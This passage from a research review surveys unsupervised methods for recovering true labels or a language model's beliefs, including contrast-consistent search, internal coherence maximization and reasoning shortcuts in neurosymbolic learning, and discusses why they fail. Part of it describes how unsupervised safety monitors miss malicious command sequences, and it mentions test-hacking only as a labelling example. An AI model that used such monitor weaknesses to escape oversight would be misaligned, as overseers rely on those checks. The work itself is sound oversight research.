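In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network gives definite but wrong readings. A network can also satisfy an "if–then" rule by never asserting the "if" part. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, test this by removing the labels of all the sixes from the training data and supplying instead the rule that if an image turned upside down looks like a 9, the original is a 6. A network that never reads a turned image as a 9 can't break this rule.

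Semantic Loss learned exactly this. On the test images of sixes, it recognized none of the sixes and never read the turned image as a 9. Its accuracy over all digits was 76.1%, compared with 88.4% for a network trained without the rule. It would still get a perfect score if measured only by how often it obeyed the rule.

Two methods did learn the missing digit. DeepStochLog, which combines networks with probabilistic grammars, recognized 97.7% of the sixes, and Takemura and Inoue's method recognized 92.3%. On a second collection of digits, the figures fell to 56.6% and 42.4%. Takemura and Inoue attribute their result partly to tying each network output to one definite logical statement. But NeurASP, which trains a network through a logic solver, also does this and recognized no sixes, so they conclude that the way a method optimizes matters too.

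In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2017) trained a network, without labels, to track a person walking through a video by requiring the predicted positions to fit a constant speed. A network that outputs the same position in every frame meets this requirement, with a speed of zero. To avoid this trivial solution, they added a term that rewards variation in the predictions. A network could increase that reward without limit by spreading the positions further apart, so they added another term to keep the predictions within a fixed range.

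In another experiment, Stewart and Ermon used the rule that one video-game character appears whenever a second one does. A model can satisfy this rule by reporting both characters in every image, so they again rewarded varied answers.

Such terms exclude constant answers but leave other symmetries. If the tracking network reversed left and right, the speed would still be constant, with the same variation and range. The symmetry disappears in their experiment with a thrown object, where the rule includes the strength and direction of gravity. A network that inverted the heights would break this rule because the object would appear to accelerate upward.

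### Which remedies work

More images of the same digit pairs would remove none of the shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd, because they would only repeat the same eight sums. Adding just one new pair, 0 + 1 = 1, would leave only the correct mapping. But when the rules themselves are symmetric, even data that covers every combination can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights, or a pair of bits from its reverse.

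A second task with different rules can exclude wrong labelings that the first task allows. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, which also come out right if the network reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. All three methods scored about zero on the digits. When the networks also had to predict the products of the same pairs, the digit scores rose to 98 or more. The product 1 × 3 = 3 excludes the wrong reading, which would give 0 × 4 = 0.

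Labels for a few concepts also reduce the number of mappings that fit the rules. Takemura and colleagues needed to fix only one or two symbols in each MNIST task to leave a single mapping. They needed to fix 21 for BDD-OIA, and none of their strategies worked for SDD-OIA. Concept labels can slightly lower the score on the outputs. On BDD-OIA, they raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2.

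Training may not find the correct solution even when it is the only one. In MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for the digits 4 and 9 rule out every mapping except the correct one. When Marconato and colleagues added only these labels, the best digit score among the three methods was 21.5. They then added a term that encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often. Two of the methods reached 88.0 and 98.6, while the third, Semantic Loss, reached 41.5.

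Takemura and Inoue found a similar gap with MNIST-Half, where the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three mappings from images to digits fit these sums, and the two wrong ones get 0 and 1 right but misread 2, 3 and 4. NeurASP and Takemura and Inoue's own method each averaged 41.1% accuracy over ten runs. Zeros and ones make up 41% of the test images, so every run probably ended in one of the wrong mappings.

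Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct mapping. After this addition, a version of NeurASP whose rules specified which digits made up each sum reached 97.4%. A version with only the general rule for addition stayed at 41.1%, but reached 91.5% after Takemura and Inoue also added 0 + 3 = 3. Specifying the digits is close to labeling them, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well a method learns from sums alone.

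Another method, Logic Tensor Networks, stayed at 19.1% accuracy no matter how many sums were added. That is the share of zeros in the test images, which suggests that the network read every digit as 0. Reading every digit as 0 gets most of the sums wrong, so ambiguity in the rules can't explain it.

### Renaming everything

Hilary Putnam (1981) argues more generally in *Reason, Truth and History* that the truth of a set of sentences can't settle what its words refer to. Given an interpretation that makes all the sentences true, we can exchange the objects in the world by any one-to-one scheme. Each name then refers to the object that replaces its old one, and each predicate applies to the replacements of the things it applied to before. Every sentence keeps its truth value, although "cat" may now refer to cherries. Digit sums allow fewer exchanges because "plus" keeps its usual meaning. If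 a network could also reinterpret "plus", any renaming of the digits would fit.

David Lewis (1984) replies in *Putnam's Paradox* that some interpretations are more natural than others. Other things being equal, a word refers to a class of things that really resemble one another, such as cats, rather than to an arbitrary collection. Putnam had objected that any such condition is just one more sentence, open to reinterpretation like the rest. Lewis answers that naturalness is a fact about the world and limits what words can refer to whether or not anyone states it. This gives a reason to prefer "red light" to "red light or pedestrian" as the meaning of a concept, but no reason to prefer the correct reading of two bits to the reversed one, since both readings sort the images into the same two classes and differ only in which class is called 0.

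## The view that a good fit usually recovers the right labels

On the most hopeful view of inductive bias, a learner usually finds the right labeling among the many that fit. The argument is that wrong labelings may fit a few checks by luck but seldom fit many different ones, and that a trained model is already biased toward labelings that follow real distinctions among its inputs. Theorems with exact conditions support this view for label proportions. The case for language models rests on a conjecture about what the models represent and on a growing set of experiments.

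### Nearly pure bags

Yu and colleagues analyze the plainest way to learn from proportions, which is to choose the classifier whose predicted shares come closest to the known ones. Suppose at least a share 1 − η of a bag's instances have the same label, and the classifier's predicted share for that bag is off by at most ε. The classifier then labels at least a share

1 − 2η − ε

of the bag's instances correctly. To see why, take a bag of *r* instances that are mostly positive. It has at most η*r* negatives, so there are at most η*r* false positives. The count is off by at most ε*r*, so the false negatives can number at most (η + ε)*r*. Together the mistakes come to at most (2η + ε)*r*.

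Some bags will be less pure than this, and the classifier will predict the shares in some bags badly. If a bag fails the purity condition with probability at most ρ and the accuracy condition with probability at most δ, it meets both with probability at least 1 − δ − ρ. Over many bags, the fraction of correct answers is very likely to be near (1 − δ − ρ)(1 − 2η − ε) or higher. With η = 0.05, ε = 0.02 and both failure rates at 5%, that product is 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%.

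This guarantee isn't impressive for bags that are 95% pure, since giving everyone in such a bag the majority label would get at least 95% of the answers right. But that method requires knowing a person's bag and its share of positives, while the classifier uses the person's own features and so can also label people who belong to no bag. The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly as bags become more mixed. It is only 50% at 75% purity, even if the predicted shares are exact, and zero for half-positive bags.

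### Why many varied bags expose errors

Mixed bags can still be enough if their instances are drawn at random. Suppose a classifier is wrong about a randomly drawn instance with probability β, and its false positives are as common as its false negatives in the population. Yu and colleagues consider this balance a mild assumption, because an analyst can usually achieve it by shifting the classifier's cutoff. They derive the exact probability that such a classifier matches a bag's share of positives, but the standard deviation shows the main idea. In a bag of *r* independent draws, each instance raises the error in the count of positives by one with probability β/2, lowers it by one with probability β/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The error therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(β*r*).

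If a classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the difference between its predicted count of positives and the true count in a bag of 100 has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The classifier will match the exact count of one bag about 9% of the time, and of ten bags in a row about three times in 100 billion. A classifier that reverses every label would also fail to match the counts. If a bag has 46 positives, it predicts 54, so it is right only when a bag has exactly 50, which happens about 8% of the time for random bags even if the population is evenly split.

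A learner that can choose among more classifiers is more likely to find one that matches the counts by chance. For example, a linear classifier on nine features has a VC dimension of 10. On ten bags of 100, it can produce up to about 10²⁴ labelings, so a few could well match all ten counts by chance. On 40 bags, it can produce up to about 10³⁰, but the probability that a given classifier with a 20% error rate matches every count falls to about 10⁻⁴². By this rough calculation, any classifier with that error rate is very unlikely to match the counts of 40 random bags by chance, even when the learner can choose among all of them.

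Yu and colleagues also prove a result for a finite population whose members enter each bag independently and with equal probability. If a classifier nearly always predicts the shares to within ε, the fraction of the population it mislabels is at most on the order of ε²*r*, where *r* is now the average bag size. With ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 1% for bags of 100 and 10% for bags of 1,000. Individual errors have more opportunity to cancel in large bags, so predicting the share to within one percentage point is less reassuring there.

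The bound also loosens if some people appear in bags much less often than others, because a classifier can mislabel them with little effect on the counts.

These arguments assume that the analyst knows the share among the people actually in each bag. Yu and colleagues also consider an analyst who has an area's published vote share and the features of a random sample of its residents. The share in a sample of about 740 people has a 95% chance of being within five percentage points of the published one. But the analyst can't see how the sample's share deviates from the area's. Those deviations reveal a wrong classifier when bags are random, so without them the analyst can learn only from the differences between areas.

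### Predicting income from census groups

Yu and colleagues tested such differences on the records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. Each record has 123 yes-or-no attributes on subjects such as education, marital status and working hours, which they used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. The only income information they gave it in training was the share of high earners in each group, and they tuned its settings by how well it predicted group shares.

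| Grouping | Number of bags | Error of the trained classifier | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native country | 41 | 18.75% | 24.02% |
| Education | 16 | 19.61% | 22.29% |
| Occupation | 15 | 18.19% | 24.28% |
| Relationship | 5 | 18.59% | 24.19% |
| Race | 5 | 24.02% | 24.28% |

The baseline gives each person the majority answer of their group, which for most groupings is close to giving everyone the same answer. Grouping by occupation removed a quarter of the baseline's mistakes. Grouping by race removed almost none, and the difference was within the variation between runs. The number of bags can't be the reason, because grouping by relationship also produced only five. Yu and colleagues explain that people's attributes were distributed very similarly across the racial groups, so most of those bags were redundant, since they put nearly the same requirement on the classifier.

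The good results are well above what the theorems guarantee. If a quarter of a group is in the minority, the purity bound guarantees only that about half the answers are right, and nobody drew these groups at random. Yet the classifier trained on occupations was right about 82% of the time. Presumably a linear rule captures fairly well how income depends on the attributes, and few wrong linear rules fit 15 dissimilar occupations. An analyst could also have anticipated the failure with race by looking at the attributes of each group's members before training.

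### Few truth-like features

For language models, the constraints are usually rules of consistency. Burns and colleagues found that CCS, which requires a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values, averaged 71% accuracy on their tasks, against 67% for asking the models directly. In 2022 Collin Burns, the paper's first author, explained why he expected such methods to work even for models that know more than people do. His argument has four hypotheses:

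1. A model consistently represents only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that behave like truth under negation. Whether a claim is true and whether people would think it true both help to predict text. Whether Bill Gates in particular would think it true seldom does.
2. Researchers can find all of these features, for example by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with those already found.
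3. One of the features is the model's own belief about whether the claim is true. A model that reads a series of correct answers to hard questions will predict the next answer better if it keeps track of whether the speaker is right.
4. Researchers can work out which of the features is the model's belief without using labels. On questions that no human can answer, for example, a feature for human opinion should hover near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident.

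If the first three hold, very little information is missing. Burns guessed that one to three bits would identify the model's belief among the candidates. He thought that even needing ten bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 candidates, would not change much.

One critic replied that a model could have an enormous number of truth-like features. Suppose a model represents each of *d* unrelated facts along its own axis, with the statement at +1 and its negation at −1. For each fact, +1 can be read as either true or false. Each combination of readings defines a direction in the model's activations that gives every statement and its negation opposite values, so 2ᵈ directions satisfy the CCS rule. The critic doubted that real models store facts so neatly but expected something similar for groups of facts, such as those accepted by one political party and not the other. A hundred such groups would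 give 2¹⁰⁰ directions. Another critic pointed out that language models are good at playing roles, so they might represent hundreds of viewpoints that disagree in complicated ways.

A defender answered that a model has too few parameters to compute exponentially many features. He estimated that the number it can compute grows no faster than about *d*² log *d*, where *d* is now the number of dimensions in the activations. The first critic replied that CCS accepts any direction that satisfies its rule, whether or not the model uses it. The limit therefore helps only if the search can pick out the features the model uses, and the critic did not know what condition would make it do that.

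Checking further rules of logic is a more promising defense. If a feature marks both "P" and "if P then Q" as true, it should also mark Q as true. A direction that reverses facts arbitrarily will soon break this rule, so most of the 2ᵈ directions would fail if there were many such checks. But a direction that matches a coherent but mistaken worldview would pass. The first hypothesis then depends on how many coherent viewpoints a model represents, which is far fewer than 2ᵈ but may still be more than a few.

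Some evidence counts against using uncertainty to tell the candidates apart. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. Every unsupervised method they tested gave nearly equally confident scores to both, even though some ranked the mathematical solutions well. They did not look for a separate feature for human opinion, so this isn't a direct test of Burns's proposal. But his proposal needs a feature to stay near 50% when it has no basis for an answer, and the scores from these methods did not.

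### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues accept that many features satisfy the CCS rule and add a stronger requirement. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score

α · Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all other labeled examples) − number of inconsistent pairs.

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example *xᵢ*, the pretrained model assigns a probability to the label *yᵢ* given the other labeled examples. The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can recognize. The second term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a math problem can't both be true. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

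They illustrate the score with four claims. Two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same opposing comparisons between hacking a program's tests and writing correct code. Consistency alone reduces the 16 possible labelings to four. One of these rates honesty as more harmless than lying but hacking as more harmless than correct code, and another reverses both judgments, so neither follows a single concept. The remaining two are the intended labeling and its exact reverse. CCS could not determine which of these was intended, but ICM has the model predict "True" or "False" after a claim in plain language, so the model's understanding of "harmless" makes the intended labeling more likely.

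Trying every labeling would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any inconsistencies this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks over time so that the search accepts fewer drops in score. The search can also return to examples it has already labeled, which lets it correct early mistakes.

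Wen and colleagues then trained models from Meta's Llama 3 family on the labels that ICM produced. The table compares these models' accuracy on test data with that of models trained on correct or human labels. For the CCS figures, Wen and colleagues again used the true labels to choose the better of CCS's two readings.

| Task | ICM | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
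| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Helpful and harmless answers | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not reported |

The last task, in which the model picks which of two blog posts a man wrote, matters most for the hopeful view. Human annotators got only 60% of these pairs right, so the model could not have reached 80% accuracy by imitating their judgments.

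Two further experiments suggest that the search doesn't succeed by luck. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately. ICM's labels were also better for training than equally accurate labels with random errors, perhaps because its errors fit how the model already represented the task. The consistency rule mattered more on some tasks than others. Without it, the search on helpful and harmless answers almost always ended with the same label on every example.

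In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs, then used those labels to build a reward model, which scores answers during training. With it they trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which they compared with an assistant whose reward model came from high-quality human labels. The two did equally well on average, but the one trained with ICM labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the result shows agreement with that model's standards, which may differ from correctness.

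Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not do. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. The intended labels were perfectly consistent and followed a very simple rule, but the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. The hopeful view therefore holds only if the model already connects the intended concept with the task.

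### Attempts to reproduce the result

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) examined which parts of ICM produce its gains. It measured how far each method closed the gap between a model prompted with no examples and one prompted with many correctly labeled examples. Showing the model examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so the examples must help in other ways, such as by clarifying the task and its format. A simple method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and made them consistent closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

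This supports the claim that models already have the relevant concepts, but it makes ICM's search look less important. It also suggests that the standard tasks are easy. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that nearly matching correct labels on them "is not a very high bar".

They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. When they ran the official code, the accuracy of its labels for helpful and harmless answers rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished a batch of 256. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

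The result on common misconceptions has another weakness. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that task came from the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if both were true or both were false, and opposite labels otherwise. The rule therefore allows only two labelings for each question, the correct one and its reverse, however many answers there are. If the model recognizes a single answer as plainly false, the rule gives the correct labels for all the others. The 90.9% in the table may therefore be partly due to information that an unsupervised method should not have.

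The match with correct labels also disappeared with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels improved by about ten percentage points. Those trained with the simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. A model probably learns something new from more correct labels, whereas unsupervised methods can only draw out what it has already learned. The team did not run ICM at this size because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples.

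Other researchers have applied the algorithm in areas where correct labels are hard to define. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies it to moral judgments on three benchmark datasets. Benchmark labels are weaker evidence there than in mathematics, because people with different moral theories may reject the labels.

### Where the missing supervision comes from

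It is puzzling that coherence should lead to truth, since falsehoods can be coherent too. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, answer that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the model gives them when it predicts each answer given the ones before it. A set with high joint probability has a short description because a code based on the model's predictions can record it in few bits. Maximizing coherence therefore favors simple answers, and the model's training determines what counts as simple.

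ICM's score is closely related to the joint probability of the labels, but it can rank sets of labels differently. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to two claims both being false and 1% to both being true. Either label then determines the other, so mutual predictability is equally high for "both true" and "both false", even though "both false" is far more probable. ICM's score can therefore reward labels for supporting one another even when the whole set is implausible. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have worried about similar circularity in theories that justify beliefs by their mutual support.

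Their main theorem concerns a learner that has *N* trusted labels as well as unlabeled questions. The learner chooses the set of answers π that agrees with the largest share of the trusted labels, after subtracting the penalty

√((−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*).

Here P(π) is the prior probability of that set of answers, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the one whose prior is closest to the process that generates the right answers gives the best worst-case guarantee. They argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice.

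For a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe, with δ = 0.05, the penalty in this formula is about 0.10 with 10,000 trusted labels and 0.32 with 1,000. With no trusted labels, the formula has no finite value. For learning without any labels, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when coherence alone leads to the same answers. If the pretrained model gives a popular misconception a higher probability than the truth, coherence will favor the misconception. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) also reports that one natural method designed for the worst case can't guarantee an improvement in general.

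### Conditions that are hard to verify

The view that a good fit usually recovers the right labels is easiest to check for label proportions. The published shares show how pure the bags are, and the features show whether the bags differ. It is harder to establish whether people were placed in bags at random. They may be in a bag for reasons that are related to the label but not captured by their recorded features, and the counts won't show this.

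With language models, more of the conditions for recovering the right labels are hidden. Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations used unusually favorable data, with balanced classes, clear answers and no feature more prominent than truth. An overseer without labels often can't tell whether a new dataset is balanced. When 99% or 100% of the command sequences in a training set were safe, none of the unsupervised methods scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences over malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overseer couldn't see this failure, because the method would still return a full set of labels. The poem task has the same problem, since labels based on some other idea of quality could be just as coherent as labels based on the sun.

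Canavan and colleagues tried to depend less on any single feature by combining 128 or 256 candidate predictors, in the hope that at least one would track the truth. One version gave each predictor a vote and reversed those that disagreed with the majority. Combining predictors helped against some distracting features but was not reliable. A majority vote can't help much if most of the predictors follow the same wrong feature.

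Burns argued that if a method uses no human labels, its success on questions people can check is some evidence that it also works on questions they can't, because it treats a question the same way whether or not people know the answer. But on checkable questions, the truth is usually what an informed person would say. A method that finds human opinion would therefore pass the same tests and fail only on questions people can't check.

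Better evidence would come from tasks that people do badly but for which someone has recorded the right answers, such as the gender task. ICM scored 80% on that task, well above the annotators' 60%. But when Shrivastava and colleagues repeated it, the model scored about 75% when asked directly and only about 78% when the prompt was full of correct labels. The model was better at the task than the annotators, but direct questions were enough to bring out nearly all of that ability.

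## The view that the learner follows the most salient feature

Much of the evidence that learners follow the most salient feature, whether or not that feature is truth, comes from tests of CCS, whose training objective is simple enough to analyze exactly.

### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and a language model whose weights stay fixed. The "Yes" and "No" versions of each question form a contrast pair. CCS records the model's activations at the last token (the final word or piece of a word) of each version.

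Burns and colleagues expect the activations in a pair to differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other is false. To remove the effect of the final word, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts this average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. If "Yes" is the right answer to about half the questions, this normalization leaves the effect of truth in place.

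A probe, which is a small classifier, then turns the normalized activations φ into a probability:

*p* = σ(θ · φ + *b*)

Here θ is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Write *p*⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and *p*⁻ for the probability that the "No" text is true. Training chooses θ and *b* to minimize the average over all questions of

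[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term, on the right, is small when at least one of them is close to zero.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
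| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe trained with only the consistency term could assign 0.5 to every text, and one trained with only the confidence term could classify every text as false. After training, CCS answers a question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and choosing "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output from language models, uses labels to decide which end of the CCS scale means "true", because an answer and its reverse have the same loss under CCS.

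Burns and colleagues argue that few features of a language model other than truth are likely to behave this way under negation. They also tested whether CCS could find the right answers when the model's own output was wrong, by placing wrongly answered questions before each real one. In the model UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe had apparently found something that the misleading text did not change. Most of the other models answered equally well with or without the misleading text, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

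### Any yes-or-no feature has the optimal loss

Farquhar and colleagues reject the claim that few features satisfy the objective. Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example according to whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Then:

- The consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero.
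- The probe's answer is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*.

The loss can't be lower than zero, so the letter-counting rule is as good as truth by this measure. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, and all have a loss of zero because CCS checks each pair separately.

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so real probes only approach this ideal, but the second theorem extends the result to them. For any probe and any desired set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe outputs one minus each of the original's two probabilities, and it matches the original everywhere else.

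For example, a probe that outputs 0.8 and 0.3 answers "Yes". After the replacement it outputs 0.2 and 0.7 and answers "No". The probabilities add up to 1.1 before the replacement and 0.9 after it, so the consistency term is 0.01 in both cases.

The confidence term needs a small correction for this to work. In the original version it is 0.09 before the replacement and 0.04 after it, because it rewards probabilities near zero but not those near one. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with

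min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻)²,

which is 0.04 in both cases. They see no reason to want the original term's bias toward low probabilities, and they use the corrected version in their experiments as well.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem shows that a model's activations allow such a probe, or that training would find it. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. If nothing in them varies with the number of letters in a question, no choice of weights will reproduce the letter rule on new questions. This restriction may be much weaker on the training questions. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that a training set can easily have fewer texts than the activations have dimensions, and a linear probe can then fit almost any pattern in it. The theorems therefore remove one argument for expecting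 CCS to find truth, but experiments are needed to show what it does find.

### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on three language models: T5-11B; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They compared it with two standard techniques that ignore consistency and use only the difference between the two sets of activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. They ran every method from 50 random starting points and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss run of ten. A probe trained on correct labels did well throughout, so the right answers could be recovered from the activations.

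In the first experiment, the methods had to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The team added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, all the methods sorted the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, when the words were added. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts by the added word. The CCS runs fell into two groups, and many predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

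Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so a CCS probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to respond to a combination of the word and the label, giving a high probability to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", and a low probability to the other two combinations. The model's activations evidently represented this combination strongly, although it is useless for judging a review.

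The results varied by model and task. When the task was to identify the topic of an encyclopedia text, the strongest direction in Chinchilla's activations followed the correct answer and the next strongest followed the added word. PCA and k-means did well on this task, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, though some CCS runs still learned them.

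### A character's opinion

Real data is unlikely to contain "Banana" and "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen verdict from her on each review. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. This time the CCS runs agreed with one another.

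The prompt makes this result likely because it states that everyone copies Alice, then ends with someone else giving an opinion. A model trained to predict text should predict that this person will agree with her. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the methods may have found a feature other than Alice's opinion. A feature that records whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches the one used earlier in the prompt would give the same results. For T5-FLAN-XXL, a single statement of her view did not produce a clear effect, so the team used five.

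In another experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the question being tested. It included three examples of her naming a short text's topic, correctly for one about an album and wrongly for two about companies, along with the explanation that she avoids the word "company" because she opposes capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. Almost half the CCS probes on Chinchilla learned to predict Alice's answers, so they were wrong about companies and right about other topics. The remaining CCS probes, as well as PCA and k-means, mostly gave the correct topics.

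If CCS always followed the most salient feature, all its runs in this experiment would have found the same one. The runs differed only in their random starting points, so truth and Alice's opinion both seem to have been salient enough for CCS to find. Keeping the run with the lowest loss would help find truth only if truth had a lower loss than her opinion, and the theorems give no reason to expect that.

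Of the two smaller models, T5-FLAN-XXL gave accurate answers for both companies and other topics. Probes on T5-11B mostly learned whether a text was about a company and were only about 60% accurate on other topics. This happened even when Alice always answered correctly in the prompt, so the distraction came from the task itself.

These results seem to conflict with the test on UnifiedQA, in which wrong examples did not mislead CCS. The wrong answers in that test had no pattern or motive, whereas Alice's errors followed a rule that the prompt explained. The tests also used different models, so we can't tell which difference explains the results.

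### Wording and the role of consistency

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test without any inserted feature. They wrote three versions of a prompt for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. On Chinchilla, the methods were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid popular myths, and PCA and k-means improved the most. The team regards such wording as irrelevant to what the model knows, though one could reply that the instruction clarifies what counts as a true answer. Either way, someone without labels would not know which prompt to trust.

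CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would, even though PCA ignores consistency under negation. If that consistency were what leads CCS to truth, the two methods should give different answers. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons's observation that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. The agreement alone is weak evidence, because two methods that both found the model's knowledge would also both make errors where that knowledge has gaps. Together with the near-equal accuracy, however, it suggests that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and that the CCS loss adds little.

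In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023, *Discussion*) estimate a more than 95% chance that CCS won't directly help with alignment strategies, and a 70% chance that consistency-based methods in general won't.

### Salience as variance

Calling a feature salient explains little unless someone can measure salience separately from the result. Schouten and Bloem offer a measure for CCS by testing what each term of the loss does. They trained probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using both terms or only one. The table shows average accuracy over 30 starting points.

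| Task | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and their countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency term barely reduced the probes' accuracy, but removing the confidence term lowered it by 26 to 35 percentage points. The confidence term must do more than prevent the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which is the usual explanation for it, because accuracy did not recover when Schouten and Bloem excluded that solution by other means.

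A sigmoid outputs a probability near 0 or 1 only if the weighted sum θ · φ is far from zero. For weights of a given overall size, this happens along directions in which the activations vary widely. The confidence term therefore pulls the probe toward high-variance directions. The measurements on film reviews agree with this. Probes trained only for consistency had almost no component along the main directions of variance, while those trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first of them. (The cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

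This bias is useful when truth varies a lot, as it tends to in contrast pairs, where the two texts differ in little else. It's harmful when another difference between the texts varies more. Schouten and Bloem found a naturally occurring example in COPA, a set of questions that ask which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. CCS averaged 59% on COPA and reached 68% at best.

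They then measured how strongly the two texts in each pair contrast along every direction. In COPA, the direction with the strongest contrast followed the mood of the answers, with high values for unpleasant events, such as a host's guests going hungry, and low values for pleasant ones, such as the guests being gracious. The direction with the second strongest contrast predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. The model therefore represented plausibility, but less strongly than the difference between pleasant and unpleasant events.

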